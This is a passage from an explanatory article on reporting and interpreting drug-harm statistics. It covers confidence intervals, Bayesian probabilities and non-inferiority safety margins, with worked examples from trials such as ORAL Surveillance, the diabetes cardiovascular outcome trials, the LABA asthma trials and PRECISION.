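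Patients also need to know how many extra cancers this would mean. Over roughly three years, about 1.9 of every 1,000 patients on placebo and 5.4 of every 1,000 on pioglitazone developed bladder cancer, a difference of 3.5 per 1,000. A common way to convert the upper bound to extra cases is to subtract 1 and multiply by the placebo rate, which gives 6.85 × 1.9, or 13 per 1,000.

That figure is too high, because the base rate comes from only five cases on placebo. The relative risk could be as high as 7.85 mostly because the true rate on placebo might be lower than the observed rate, and multiplying a lower rate by eight gives fewer extra cancers. An interval calculated directly from the difference between the two rates runs from 0.2 to 6.7 extra cases per 1,000. Multiplying the relative risk by a base rate works better when the base rate comes from a larger source than the trial.

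If the benign tumor that Singh and Loke removed from the placebo group is put back, the relative risk is 2.36, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 6.13. The interval includes 1, so the result is no longer significant, but the upper bound on the difference falls only from 6.7 to 6.4 extra cases per 1,000. Anyone who relied on significance would reverse their conclusion because of one benign tumor, even though the upper bound gives almost as much reason to worry as before.

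### Two studies of atrial fibrillation

In a dispute over whether COX-2 inhibitors cause atrial fibrillation, some researchers ignored most of the confidence interval. COX-2 inhibitors are a group of painkillers that includes rofecoxib and celecoxib, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that makes a stroke three to four times as likely.

Schmidt, Christiansen and colleagues (2011), in *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and risk of atrial fibrillation or flutter*, compared 32,602 Danish patients who had atrial fibrillation or flutter with about 326,000 people of the same age and sex. They found a relative risk of 1.20 for people currently taking the newer COX-2 inhibitors. Chao and colleagues (2013), in *The association between the use of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation*, studied 7,280 patients in Taiwan and concluded that use of COX-2 inhibitors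 "was not significantly related" to atrial fibrillation, except in patients with chronic kidney or lung disease.

Schmidt and Rothman (2014), who had both worked on the Danish study, objected in *Mistaken inference caused by reliance on and misinterpretation of a significance test*, a letter to the journal. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) made the case widely known in *Retire statistical significance*, a comment in Nature. They pointed out that the Taiwanese researchers had contrasted their result with the earlier one even though both studies found the same relative risk.

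The last column of the table shows the relative risks as extra cases, using an assumed base rate of 10 cases per 1,000 people a year. This is roughly the rate implied by a similar conversion in the Danish study.

| Study | Relative risk (95% interval) | p value | Extra cases per 1,000 users a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.20 (1.09 to 1.33) | 0.0003 | 2.0 (0.9 to 3.3) |
| Taiwan | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.48) | 0.09 | 2.0 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

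The Taiwanese study was less precise than the Danish study it supposedly contradicted, so it ruled out less harm. Its upper bound allows almost five extra cases per 1,000 users a year, compared with about three in the Danish study. Its data fit a 44% increase in risk exactly as well as they fit no increase. Combining the two results, weighted by precision, leaves the relative risk at 1.20 and narrows the interval to about 1.10 to 1.31. The Taiwanese study therefore slightly strengthened the evidence of harm.

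The number of extra cases also depends on who takes the drug, since atrial fibrillation is far more common in old age. The Taiwanese upper bound means one extra case a year for every 2,000 users if the annual base rate is 1 per 1,000, and about one for every 100 if it is 20 per 1,000.

The Danish study contains a similar pair of results for two older painkillers. Among people who had just started treatment, the relative risk was 1.43 for ibuprofen (1.28 to 1.59) and 1.44 for naproxen (0.97 to 2.12). Only the ibuprofen result was significant, because 389 of the patients with atrial fibrillation had just started ibuprofen, compared with 30 for naproxen. Schmidt and colleagues described the results for individual drugs as similar and did not conclude that naproxen was safer.

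These results do not prove that COX-2 inhibitors cause atrial fibrillation. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for other differences between people who take a drug and people who don't. Schmidt and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.51 for the newer COX-2 inhibitors, with an interval from 1.37 to 1.67, before they adjusted for other illnesses and medicines. The adjusted relative risk was 1.20, well outside that interval. They had no data on smoking or body weight, and adjusting for those might have changed the estimate again.

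Reviews can also leave out the interval where readers need it. *Exploring Anti-Inflammatory Treatment as Upstream Therapy in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* describes a Swedish study of 7 million people. The review gives a hazard ratio of 1.35 (1.19 to 1.54) for etoricoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, but reports only that celecoxib was not associated with atrial fibrillation. Readers can't tell whether the study ruled out a 20% increase in risk on celecoxib or just failed to detect one.

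### What guidelines and journals ask for

The CONSORT Harms 2022 guideline recommends that investigators report relative and absolute effect sizes for harms as well as benefits, with a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval. It also recommends reporting zero events when investigators observed no harms, which lets readers apply the rule of three. The 2004 version had limited effect. Junqueira and colleagues looked at reviews covering 522 trials and found that the share of trials following an item in that version ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the item. Reporting had improved only slightly since its release.

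Junqueira and colleagues meant their checklist to serve until the main CONSORT guideline was updated. That update, explained in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), incorporates parts of the harms guideline. Under the updated checklist, trial reports should give an effect size and interval for every primary and secondary outcome. The separate item on harms covers only "all harms or unintended events in each group."

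Investigators should therefore report an interval for any harm they named in advance as an outcome. For an unexpected harm, they could satisfy the checklist's wording by reporting only the counts, such as 4 heart attacks on the drug and 2 on placebo. Readers could still calculate the interval from those counts, but few will.

The New England Journal of Medicine's 2019 guidelines generally ask for estimates and confidence intervals instead of p values when investigators planned no correction for multiple tests. For harms, the journal's editors accept a false-positive rate above 5%, because harm results may point to problems in particular organs. Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020) quote this rule in *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, a review of methods for analyzing harms.

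A looser significance cut-off would help in borderline cases, such as Greenland's example of 48 events against 32 (p = 0.07), which would be significant at a cut-off of 0.10. But no reasonable cut-off would make a difference of 4 heart attacks against 2 significant.

### Objections to relying on intervals

One objection is that people will use intervals as significance tests anyway. Hemming and colleagues' survey supports this, since nearly every abstract gave the interval but only one used it. Amrhein and colleagues recommend that authors discuss the practical implications of every effect inside the interval, especially the estimate and the two ends. They also stress that the 95% level is only a convention. A 90% interval for the Taiwanese study would run from just above 1 to 1.43, so researchers who chose that level might have announced, from the same data, that the drugs raise the risk.

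Investigators should have to report the confidence interval and also explain what its upper bound would mean for patients, as RIGHT-2 did when it described an "important hazard." Investigators who have to write that a drug may cause five extra cases per 1,000 users will find it harder to conclude that it causes none.

A second objection is that recording dozens of kinds of adverse event causes problems for intervals as well as for significance tests. If investigators calculate 95% intervals for 40 of them, about two will miss the true value by chance. On average, one will be too high, which may cause a false alarm, and one will have an upper bound below the drug's real risk, which may give false reassurance. A standard correction for 40 comparisons would reduce the number of misleading intervals, but it would make every interval about 65% wider. The upper bounds, already high for rare harms,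 would then be even less informative.

Phillips and colleagues' review of methods suggests that false alarms about harms matter less if they lead only to closer monitoring in later trials. This is reasonable as long as doctors and patients understand that the alarm is provisional. But false alarms can also do harm, as the varenicline warning showed.

Investigators can present many adverse events in a single volcano plot, where each circle is one kind of event and its size shows the number of patients affected. The circle's horizontal position shows the difference between the groups, and its vertical position the p value. The plot makes a long list of events much easier to take in, but it draws attention to those with small p values. A rare but serious harm will usually appear as a small circle among the results with large p values.

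The third objection is that the two groups may not be followed for the same length of time. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to a drug and 1,000 to placebo, and investigators stop counting a patient's adverse events when the patient stops treatment. Patients take the drug for an average of eight months and the placebo for an average of a year. Thirty patients in each group have an adverse event. The relative risk is 1.0, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.65.

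But the patients on the drug had their 30 events in two-thirds as much treatment time. Per year of treatment, their rate was 1.5 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 2.49. The first interval correctly describes the proportions of patients affected but badly understates the possible effect of taking the drug for a year.

Rates per year of treatment would solve the problem if the risk stayed constant. But allergic reactions tend to come early and cancers late, so investigators may also need methods that use the time of each event. Phillips and colleagues list several, including some that count repeated events and some that account for patients who die before they could have the event. Even these methods may underestimate a harm when patients leave the trial because they are starting to feel it.

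### The probability that a harm is too large

Bayesian methods give the probability that a drug causes more than, say, two extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, if investigators specify a prior distribution. A 95% confidence interval does not give this probability.

Thirteen of the 73 methods in Phillips and colleagues' review produce probabilities of this kind. For harms they have named in advance, investigators first choose a tolerable difference in risk between the groups and a threshold probability. They might decide, for example, to stop the trial if there is at least an 80% probability that the drug causes more than two extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients. As results arrive, the investigators combine them with the prior and recalculate that probability.

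The table applies this approach to the earlier example of 4 heart attacks against 2, with 1,000 patients in each group. Under the first prior, every risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The second is equivalent to having already seen 4 heart attacks among 2,000 patients in each group, so it centers both risks on 2 per 1,000.

| Extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients on the drug | Probability with the first prior | Probability with the second prior |
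|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 77% | 71% |
| More than 2 | 48% | 14% |
| More than 5 | 13% | 0.1% |

These figures are more useful to a doctor than "no significant difference." With either prior, the drug is more likely than not to increase heart attacks, although the trial would continue under the 80% rule.

The probability of a large harm depends heavily on the prior. The second prior carries twice as much weight as the trial, and it nearly rules out more than five extra heart attacks per 1,000. As with the contrast agent discussed earlier, a prior this strong needs good evidence from similar drugs. Phillips and colleagues advise investigators to check how much their results change with the prior. When events are this rare, investigators should publish the results for several priors.

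Bayesian models can also address the problem of dozens of adverse events. A model published in 2004 groups events by body system and assumes that a drug is likely to affect related events similarly. If one heart problem is much more common on the drug but the others are not, the model treats part of that difference as chance and moves the estimate toward zero. If several heart problems are more common, it moves the estimate less. This should reduce false alarms, but it could also hide a drug's effect on a single condition, such as heart attacks, and make the drug look safer than it is.

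Some of these methods have been available since 1989, but researchers seldom use them. Phillips and colleagues did not test how well the methods perform and do not recommend any one of them. For most trials, reporting a confidence interval and explaining its upper bound in plain language would be an easier improvement.

### Reporting benefits and harms together

Whether an upper bound is acceptable depends on the drug's benefits. Five extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients might be tolerable for a cancer drug that saves many lives, but not for a mild painkiller. Totton and colleagues, in *A proposal for using benefit-risk methods*, suggest that trial reports present the main benefits and harms in one table, with the difference between groups and its confidence interval for each.

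SANAD II, a trial of epilepsy drugs, is an example. Twelve-month remission from seizures was 5 percentage points more common on zonisamide than on lamotrigine, but the confidence interval included zero. Adverse reactions affected 146 of 324 patients on zonisamide and 108 of 328 on lamotrigine. The original report gave these counts without a statistical comparison. The difference is 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 5 to 20, so zonisamide caused reactions in at least about one extra patient in 20. The investigators continued to recommend lamotrigine, which these results support.

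Totton and colleagues also combine the results into a single number, the net clinical benefit. They multiply each benefit and harm by a weight for its importance, then subtract the harms from the benefits. With equal weights, the 5-point gain in remission minus 26 points for adverse reactions gives −21 points, which favors lamotrigine.

That number is much less informative than the table. The 26 points come from adding up separate categories of reaction, so a patient with reactions in several categories counts more than once. Equal weighting also gives a year without seizures the same importance as a single reaction of any kind. If remission were more than about five times as important as the average reaction, the balance would favor zonisamide. The calculation uses only the estimates, so the result does not reflect how uncertain the 5-point gain was. Totton and colleagues acknowledge that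 proper weights would require more data, such as a survey of patients' preferences.

Even a complete table of intervals describes only group averages, so it doesn't show whether the patients who benefit are the same ones who are harmed. Totton and colleagues therefore also describe a grid that classifies each patient by both benefit and harm. They tried it on a trial of drugs for diabetic nerve pain but had only the published totals, so they made up three grids consistent with those totals. In one, benefit and harm were unrelated. In another, the patients with the most pain relief tended to have the worst side effects, and in the third they tended to have the mildest. A doctor would want to know which was true before deciding whether a patient with bad side effects should continue the treatment.

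## How does a non-inferiority margin for a harm work?

A non-inferiority margin is a limit on a drug's excess harm, set before the trial begins. The drug passes only if the upper bound of the confidence interval for that harm is below the margin. A small trial will usually fail because its confidence interval is wide. Reporting the upper bound without a margin shows how much harm the trial has not ruled out, but doesn't require it to rule out any particular amount.

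### Reversing the hypothesis

A margin reverses the usual burden of proof for harms. The null hypothesis is now that the drug is harmful, and the company has to produce evidence against it. The test has four steps:

1. Before the trial, the company and the regulator agree on a margin, such as a hazard ratio of 1.8. (A hazard ratio is a relative risk that takes account of when events happen.)
2. The null hypothesis becomes "the drug raises the risk by 80% or more."
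3. Investigators run the trial until a planned number of patients have had the event, then calculate the hazard ratio and its 95% confidence interval.
4. If the upper bound is below 1.8, they reject the null hypothesis and the drug passes. Otherwise it fails.

The upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true value in about 2.5% of trials. A drug that raises the risk by exactly 80% therefore has about a 2.5% chance of passing, and a more dangerous drug has a smaller chance. Making the trial smaller does not increase these chances. The table shows the approximate chance of passing for a drug that raises the risk by 80% and for a harmless one, in trials with two equal groups.

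| Events in the trial | Harmful drug: "no significant difference" | Harmful drug: passes the margin | Harmless drug: passes the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 45% | 2.5% | 55% |
| 122 | 10% | 2.5% | 90% |

With only 20 events, a company selling the harmful drug could probably report no significant difference, but the drug would almost never meet the margin. Harmless drugs also tend to fail small trials. Even if 44 events split evenly, 22 in each group, the upper bound would be 1.81 and the drug would fail. A failure can therefore mean either that the drug is dangerous or that the trial was too small, and readers need the interval to judge which is more likely.

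### Where the interval can fall

A difference is significant if the interval excludes 1, and the drug passes if the upper bound is below the margin. A result can therefore be non-significant and still fail. The next table uses a margin of 1.3 and two equal groups. The first four rows, each with 611 events, are examples from FDA slides for a 2018 meeting, published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018). The other three apply the same arithmetic to different event counts.

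| Events on drug and comparison | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Difference from no effect | Margin of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 and 346 | 0.77 (0.66 to 0.89) | Significantly lower | Passes |
| 296 and 315 | 0.94 (0.81 to 1.09) | Not significant | Passes |
| 316 and 295 | 1.07 (0.92 to 1.25) | Not significant | Passes |
| 326 and 285 | 1.14 (0.98 to 1.33) | Not significant | Fails |
| 10 and 10 | 1.00 (0.42 to 2.40) | Not significant | Fails |
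| 350 and 261 | 1.34 (1.14 to 1.57) | Significantly higher | Fails |
| 1,600 and 1,400 | 1.14 (1.06 to 1.23) | Significantly higher | Passes |

Four of these trials could report "no significant difference", but two of the four would fail the non-inferiority test. The one with 10 events in each group is too small, and the larger one, with 326 and 285 events, has an estimate that is too high for its size.

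In the last row, the hazard ratio is again 1.14, but with 3,000 events the drug passes even though the increase in risk is statistically significant. Both results can hold because the data are good evidence that the drug does some harm and that it raises the risk by less than 30%.

### How many events a trial needs

The number of events needed follows from the width of the confidence interval. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and D events in total. If the drug has no effect, about half of the events will occur in each group, so the standard error of the log hazard ratio will be √(2/D + 2/D) = 2/√D.

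To pass, the estimated logarithm has to be more than 1.96 standard errors below the logarithm of the margin. When the true hazard ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and 90% of trials will give an estimate no more than 1.28 standard errors above zero. For 90% power, the logarithm of the margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives:

D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

For a margin of 1.8, the logarithm is 0.588, and D is about 122. The FDA slides give the results for five margins, along with the highest estimate that would still pass and the years of follow-up needed if 3% of patients have an event each year.

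| Margin | Events for 90% power | Highest hazard ratio that passes | Patient-years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 2,933 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

Lowering the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 requires five times as many events, and excluding a 10% increase requires a trial larger than almost any company would pay for. A margin of 1.8 is also stricter than it may seem, because a drug with an observed hazard ratio of 1.3 would fail in a trial with 122 events (third column).

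These figures assume that the drug doesn't change the risk. If a drug raises the risk by 10%, a trial with 611 events has only about a 54% chance of excluding 1.3. A trial of a protective drug can exclude 1.3 with fewer events.

Uncommon harms remain difficult to study even with a margin. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 3%, investigators need about 122,000 patient-years to collect 122 events. The margin still prevents a company from presenting a much smaller trial as proof of safety.

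### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

In December 2008, the FDA began asking companies to meet two margins for new type 2 diabetes drugs. Companies had been winning approval by showing that a drug lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lowering it reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. But the FDA did not consider it a reliable guide to heart attacks and strokes, which cause most deaths among people with diabetes.

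Several studies had also suggested that treatment could harm the heart. In 1970, investigators reported that patients taking tolbutamide along with a diet died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on the diet alone. In 2005 and 2006, the experimental drug muraglitazar was linked to an unexpected increase in cardiovascular deaths, and the FDA never approved it. The alarm over rosiglitazone followed in 2007. In 2008, investigators in the ACCORD trial found more deaths among patients whose blood sugar they had lowered intensively.

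Companies' approval trials could not resolve these concerns. Participants were typically in their mid-fifties and had few other illnesses, and most trials lasted a year or less. The main trials of alogliptin, for example, included 4,702 patients but recorded only 18 major cardiovascular events. If those events had split evenly between two equal groups, the upper bound would still have been about 2.5.

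Under FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for companies, what a company should do depended on the upper bound for major cardiovascular events when it applied for approval:

| Upper bound at application | What the FDA expected |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | More evidence before applying, such as a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval possible, generally with a required trial afterward to exclude 1.3 |
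| Below 1.3 | Generally no further cardiovascular trial |

The two stages allowed patients to start using a drug after a trial of perhaps 4,000 patient-years, but the possible harm was considerable while the company collected the remaining evidence. If 3% of patients have an event each year, a drug that raises the risk by 80% causes 24 extra events per 1,000 patients a year, compared with 9 for one that raises it by 30%.

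To get better data, the FDA also asked companies to include older and sicker patients, run longer trials, and have an independent committee classify events without knowing which treatment each patient had taken. It warned them not to rely on the upper bound alone, and said that an estimated relative risk of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. Such a result would take nearly 500 events and have a lower bound of about 1.25, so it would be strong evidence of harm.

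In a 2012 guideline, European regulators asked for similar evidence but set no numerical margin, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015).

By October 2018, companies had completed nine large trials or trial programs under the FDA's rule. The table gives their results for major cardiovascular events, meaning cardiovascular death, nonfatal heart attack and nonfatal stroke. TECOS and ELIXA also counted hospitalization for unstable angina, a severe form of chest pain.

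| Drug (trial) | Patients | Events | Hazard ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (SAVOR) | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| Alogliptin (EXAMINE) | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) |
| Sitagliptin (TECOS) | 14,671 | 1,690 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| Lixisenatide (ELIXA) | 6,068 | 805 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) |
| Exenatide (EXSCEL) | 14,752 | 1,744 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
| Liraglutide (LEADER) | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
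| Semaglutide (SUSTAIN-6) | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| Empagliflozin (EMPA-REG OUTCOME) | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| Canagliflozin (CANVAS program) | 10,142 | 1,011 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) |

All nine drugs met the margin of 1.3. For four of them, the whole interval lies below 1, so trials that companies ran to exclude harm produced evidence of a benefit. The other five results are not significant, but they are much better evidence of safety than most non-significant harm results, because their upper bounds are all 1.17 or lower.

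Saxagliptin also shows how much an early estimate can change. In its trials before approval, 23 patients on the drug and 17 in smaller comparison groups had major cardiovascular events. The odds ratio was 0.52, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.0, which suggested that the drug might halve the risk. That result met both margins with only 40 events. SAVOR later recorded 1,222 events and found no reduction in risk.

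The large trials also revealed harms that the earlier ones had missed. In SAVOR, 289 patients on saxagliptin went into the hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.27 (interval 1.07 to 1.51). Heart failure did not count toward the margin. Investigators also found more amputations among patients taking canagliflozin, and more diabetic eye disease among those taking semaglutide.

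### Tofacitinib and the ORAL Surveillance trial

Tofacitinib, sold as Xeljanz, is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. It is a JAK inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces immune activity. Earlier studies had found that some patients taking it developed cancer, and that patients had higher levels of cholesterol and other fats in their blood. When the FDA approved the drug in 2012, it required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to run a safety trial.

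That trial, ORAL Surveillance, enrolled 4,362 patients aged 50 or older who had at least one additional risk factor for heart disease. Investigators randomly assigned them to 5 mg of tofacitinib twice a day, 10 mg twice a day, or an injected TNF inhibitor, an older type of arthritis drug. They followed patients for a median of four years. The main analysis combined the two tofacitinib groups and applied a margin of 1.8 separately to major cardiovascular events and to cancers other than the less dangerous skin cancers.

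Ytterberg, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Cardiovascular and Cancer Risk with Tofacitinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, reported the main results:

| Outcome | Tofacitinib (2,911 patients) | TNF inhibitor (1,451 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Difference from no effect | Margin of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 98 (3.4%) | 37 (2.5%) | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94) | Not significant | Fails |
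| Cancers | 122 (4.2%) | 42 (2.9%) | 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09) | Significantly higher | Fails |

The p value for major cardiovascular events, calculated from the confidence interval, is about 0.14, so in an ordinary trial report the investigators could have written that there was no significant difference. Because they had committed to a non-inferiority margin, they had to report that the trial had not shown tofacitinib to be acceptably safe.

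Small size does not explain this failure, because the trial had about a 90% chance of passing if tofacitinib carried the same risk as the TNF inhibitors. The tofacitinib groups together were twice as large as the comparison group, which gives a slightly less precise estimate than equal groups would for the same number of events. The 4 in the formula therefore becomes 4.5, and 90% power requires about 137 events. ORAL Surveillance recorded 135. The failure was still fairly narrow, since eight fewer events on tofacitinib would have brought the upper bound just below 1.8.

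Tofacitinib's failure to meet the margin did not prove that it raises the risk of cardiovascular events. The observed hazard ratio of 1.33 is almost exactly halfway between 1 and 1.8 on a logarithmic scale, so the data fit no increase and an 80% increase about equally well. The likelihood ratio, calculated with the formula given earlier, is only 1.15 to 1 in favor of no increase.

Ytterberg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the risk of cardiovascular events was higher with tofacitinib. Events were more common among the trial's patients who took it, but the cardiovascular result alone cannot establish that the drug increases the risk. Other results from the trial strengthened the case. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2023), patients on the higher dose died at 2.4 times the rate of those on a TNF inhibitor (interval 1.3 to 4.2) and had blood clots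 in the lungs at about eight times the rate, although the interval was wide (2.5 to 27). On the lower dose, nonfatal heart attacks were about 2.3 times as common as on a TNF inhibitor (interval 1.0 to 5.3).

FDA (2021) concluded that tofacitinib increases the risk of serious heart-related events, cancer, blood clots and death. It strengthened the boxed warning and limited the drug to patients for whom a TNF inhibitor had not worked or had caused intolerable side effects. It also restricted the JAK inhibitors baricitinib and upadacitinib in the same way, because they work similarly and nobody had tested them in a comparable trial. In January 2023, the European Medicines Agency endorsed measures to reduce the risks of JAK inhibitors used for chronic inflammatory disorders.

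The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) reports one additional major cardiovascular event for every 113 patients who took the lower dose of tofacitinib instead of a TNF inhibitor for five years, and one additional cancer for every 55. The trial had no placebo group, and TNF inhibitors may protect the heart, so some or all of the cardiovascular difference could reflect their benefit instead of harm from tofacitinib. The difference still matters to a patient choosing between the two drugs.

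The European Medicines Agency found that earlier completed trials of tofacitinib had shown no clear signs of the harms under review. Major cardiovascular events had been infrequent and had not seemed more common on 5 mg of tofacitinib than on adalimumab, a TNF inhibitor. An earlier observational study also found no difference, but its investigators had planned for 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of 2.05, so it would probably have missed an increase of the size seen in ORAL Surveillance.

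A later observational study, STAR-RA, shows how much a margin can affect the conclusion. In patients who resembled those in the trial, it found a hazard ratio of 1.24 (interval 0.90 to 1.69). *From concept to practice*, a review of JAK inhibitor safety, notes that this is close to the trial's result but that STAR-RA had no margin, which may partly explain why researchers interpreted the two studies differently. The upper bound of 1.69 would have met the 1.8 margin, although the study lacked the protection of random assignment.

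### Comparing doses and subgroups in ORAL Surveillance

ORAL Surveillance also had a secondary margin of 2.0 for comparing the two doses of tofacitinib, and the higher dose met it. Its hazard ratio relative to the lower dose was 1.15 for major cardiovascular events (interval 0.77 to 1.71) and 1.00 for cancers (interval 0.70 to 1.43). These results are evidence that the higher dose carries less than twice the lower dose's risk of these events, but both doses could be harmful.

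Pfizer (2021) announced "no evidence of a difference" between the doses in these outcomes, but the data are compatible with a 71% higher risk of cardiovascular events on the higher dose. The comparison may also understate any real difference. In February 2019, after the trial's safety board noticed more blood clots in the lungs, investigators moved patients from 10 mg to 5 mg, but the analysis still counted them in the 10 mg group.

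The margin of 1.8 applied only to the combined doses. In *Risk of major adverse cardiovascular events with tofacitinib versus tumour necrosis factor*, Charles-Schoeman, Buch and colleagues (2022) later divided patients by whether they already had disease caused by narrowed arteries. The hazard ratio was 1.98 (interval 0.95 to 4.14) for the combined doses in patients with such disease, and 1.03 (interval 0.62 to 1.73) for the lower dose in patients without it.

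That upper bound is below 1.8, but it does not establish that the lower dose is non-inferior in patients without arterial disease. The investigators chose this comparison after seeing the main results, and with enough subgroups to choose from, one will often meet a margin by chance. Charles-Schoeman and colleagues therefore say that they cannot rule out a higher risk in these patients, although they think any absolute increase is probably small.

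### Asthma trials with a margin of 2.0

Long-acting beta-agonists, or LABAs, are inhaled drugs that keep the airways open. In the SMART trial, 13 patients taking the LABA salmeterol died of asthma, compared with 3 on placebo. Many of the patients were not using inhaled steroids, which reduce inflammation in the lungs. Doctors therefore needed to know whether LABAs were also dangerous when patients took them with a steroid. Earlier studies of this combination had found no clear increase in risk, but the FDA considered them too small to settle the question.

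In 2010, the FDA required the four companies selling LABAs for asthma to test a LABA plus a steroid against a steroid alone. Each company planned a 26-week trial with 11,664 patients and a margin of 2.0 for serious asthma events, meaning hospitalization, the insertion of a breathing tube, or death. They expected 0.75% of patients to have such an event, or about 87 patients in each trial, which is close to the 88 that the formula gives.

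*Serious Asthma Events with Fluticasone plus Salmeterol versus Fluticasone Alone* (Stempel, Raphiou and colleagues, 2016) reported serious asthma events in 34 of 5,834 patients on the combination and 33 of 5,845 on the steroid alone. The hazard ratio was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.66, so the combination met the non-inferiority margin of 2.0. Only 67 patients had events instead of the planned 87, which lowered the trial's power to about 80%, but the nearly even split between the groups kept the upper bound well below the margin.

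The published p value for this result was 0.003. Because the null hypothesis was that the combination at least doubles the risk, this small p value is evidence against a doubling. An ordinary test of the same data gives a p value of about 0.9.

Three of the companies completed their trials. The fourth, Novartis, took its drug off the US market and ended its trial after enrolling about 800 patients. Busse, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting β2-Agonists*, pooled the data from all four:

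| Outcome | LABA and steroid (18,004 patients) | Steroid alone (18,006 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious asthma event | 119 (0.66%) | 108 (0.60%) | 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43) |
| Asthma attack needing steroid treatment or urgent care | 1,768 (9.8%) | 2,100 (11.7%) | 0.83 (0.78 to 0.89) |

Over six months, the combination prevented an asthma attack in about one patient in 54. If the difference in serious events between the groups were at its upper bound, the combination would cause one extra event for every 450 patients. The FDA removed the boxed warning from the combination inhalers in December 2017.

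The evidence about death is much weaker. Only four of the 36,010 patients died of asthma or needed a breathing tube because of it, and nearly all the serious events were hospitalizations. Even if those four had split evenly between the groups, the upper bound on the relative risk would have been about 7. Four patients are far too few to exclude a doubling of the risk, although Busse and colleagues write that their findings support non-inferiority for death and intubation. The trials show that these outcomes are rare with either treatment, so even a large relative increase would affect few patients over six months.

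## What can passing a safety margin fail to show?

A drug that meets a safety margin has passed a harder test than one whose trial found no significant difference, but it may still do harm. If many patients stop taking the drug, the trial can miss a harm it causes. The margin may also allow more harm than patients would accept, and it covers only the outcome investigators chose.

### When patients stop taking the drug

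Investigators usually count patients in their assigned group even after they stop treatment, as in the rosiglitazone trial RECORD. This can hide a harm, a problem statisticians call effect dilution.

Suppose a drug raises the risk of a heart attack by 50% while patients take it, and the risk returns to normal as soon as they stop. If patients take it for 60% of the follow-up period, the average increase is 60% of 50%, or 30%. The table shows how often this drug would meet a margin of 1.3 in a placebo-controlled trial with 611 events.

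| Share of follow-up spent on the drug | Average hazard ratio | Chance of meeting the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 1.30 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 1.20 | 17% |
| 20% | 1.10 | 54% |

A larger trial would not solve the problem in the last row. The confidence interval would narrow around the diluted figure of 1.10, so the drug would pass even more often.

Dilution helps the company when a trial aims to rule out harm, whereas in a trial of benefit it makes a useful drug look useless, which gives the company a reason to keep patients on treatment. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that even unsystematic flaws in a trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are. For example, if investigators mistake indigestion for heart attacks equally often in both groups, the false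 cases pull the relative risk toward 1. The same happens when patients in the comparison group start taking the drug being tested.

### The PRECISION trial of celecoxib

After Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, the FDA let the related painkiller celecoxib stay on the market but required a trial of its cardiovascular safety. In that trial, PRECISION, investigators assigned 24,081 arthritis patients at increased cardiovascular risk to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen. The main outcome was cardiovascular death, nonfatal heart attack or nonfatal stroke.

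The investigators had expected 40% of patients to stop taking their assigned drug. Nissen (2016) reports that 68.8% did, and that 27.4% stopped follow-up. On average, patients took the drug for 20 months and stayed in the trial for 34.

To guard against dilution, celecoxib had to pass two analyses. One counted all patients in their assigned groups. The other, the on-treatment analysis, counted only events while patients were taking the drug or within 30 days of stopping. In both, the estimated hazard ratio could not exceed 1.12 and the upper bound had to be below 1.33. When events occurred more slowly than planned, the investigators lowered the trial's power from 90% to 80% and raised the limit for the on-treatment upper bound to 1.40.

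| Comparison | All patients | On treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, celecoxib against naproxen | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) | 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| Main outcome, celecoxib against ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) | 0.81 (0.65 to 1.02) |
| Main outcome, ibuprofen against naproxen | 1.08 (0.90 to 1.31) | 1.12 (0.89 to 1.40) |
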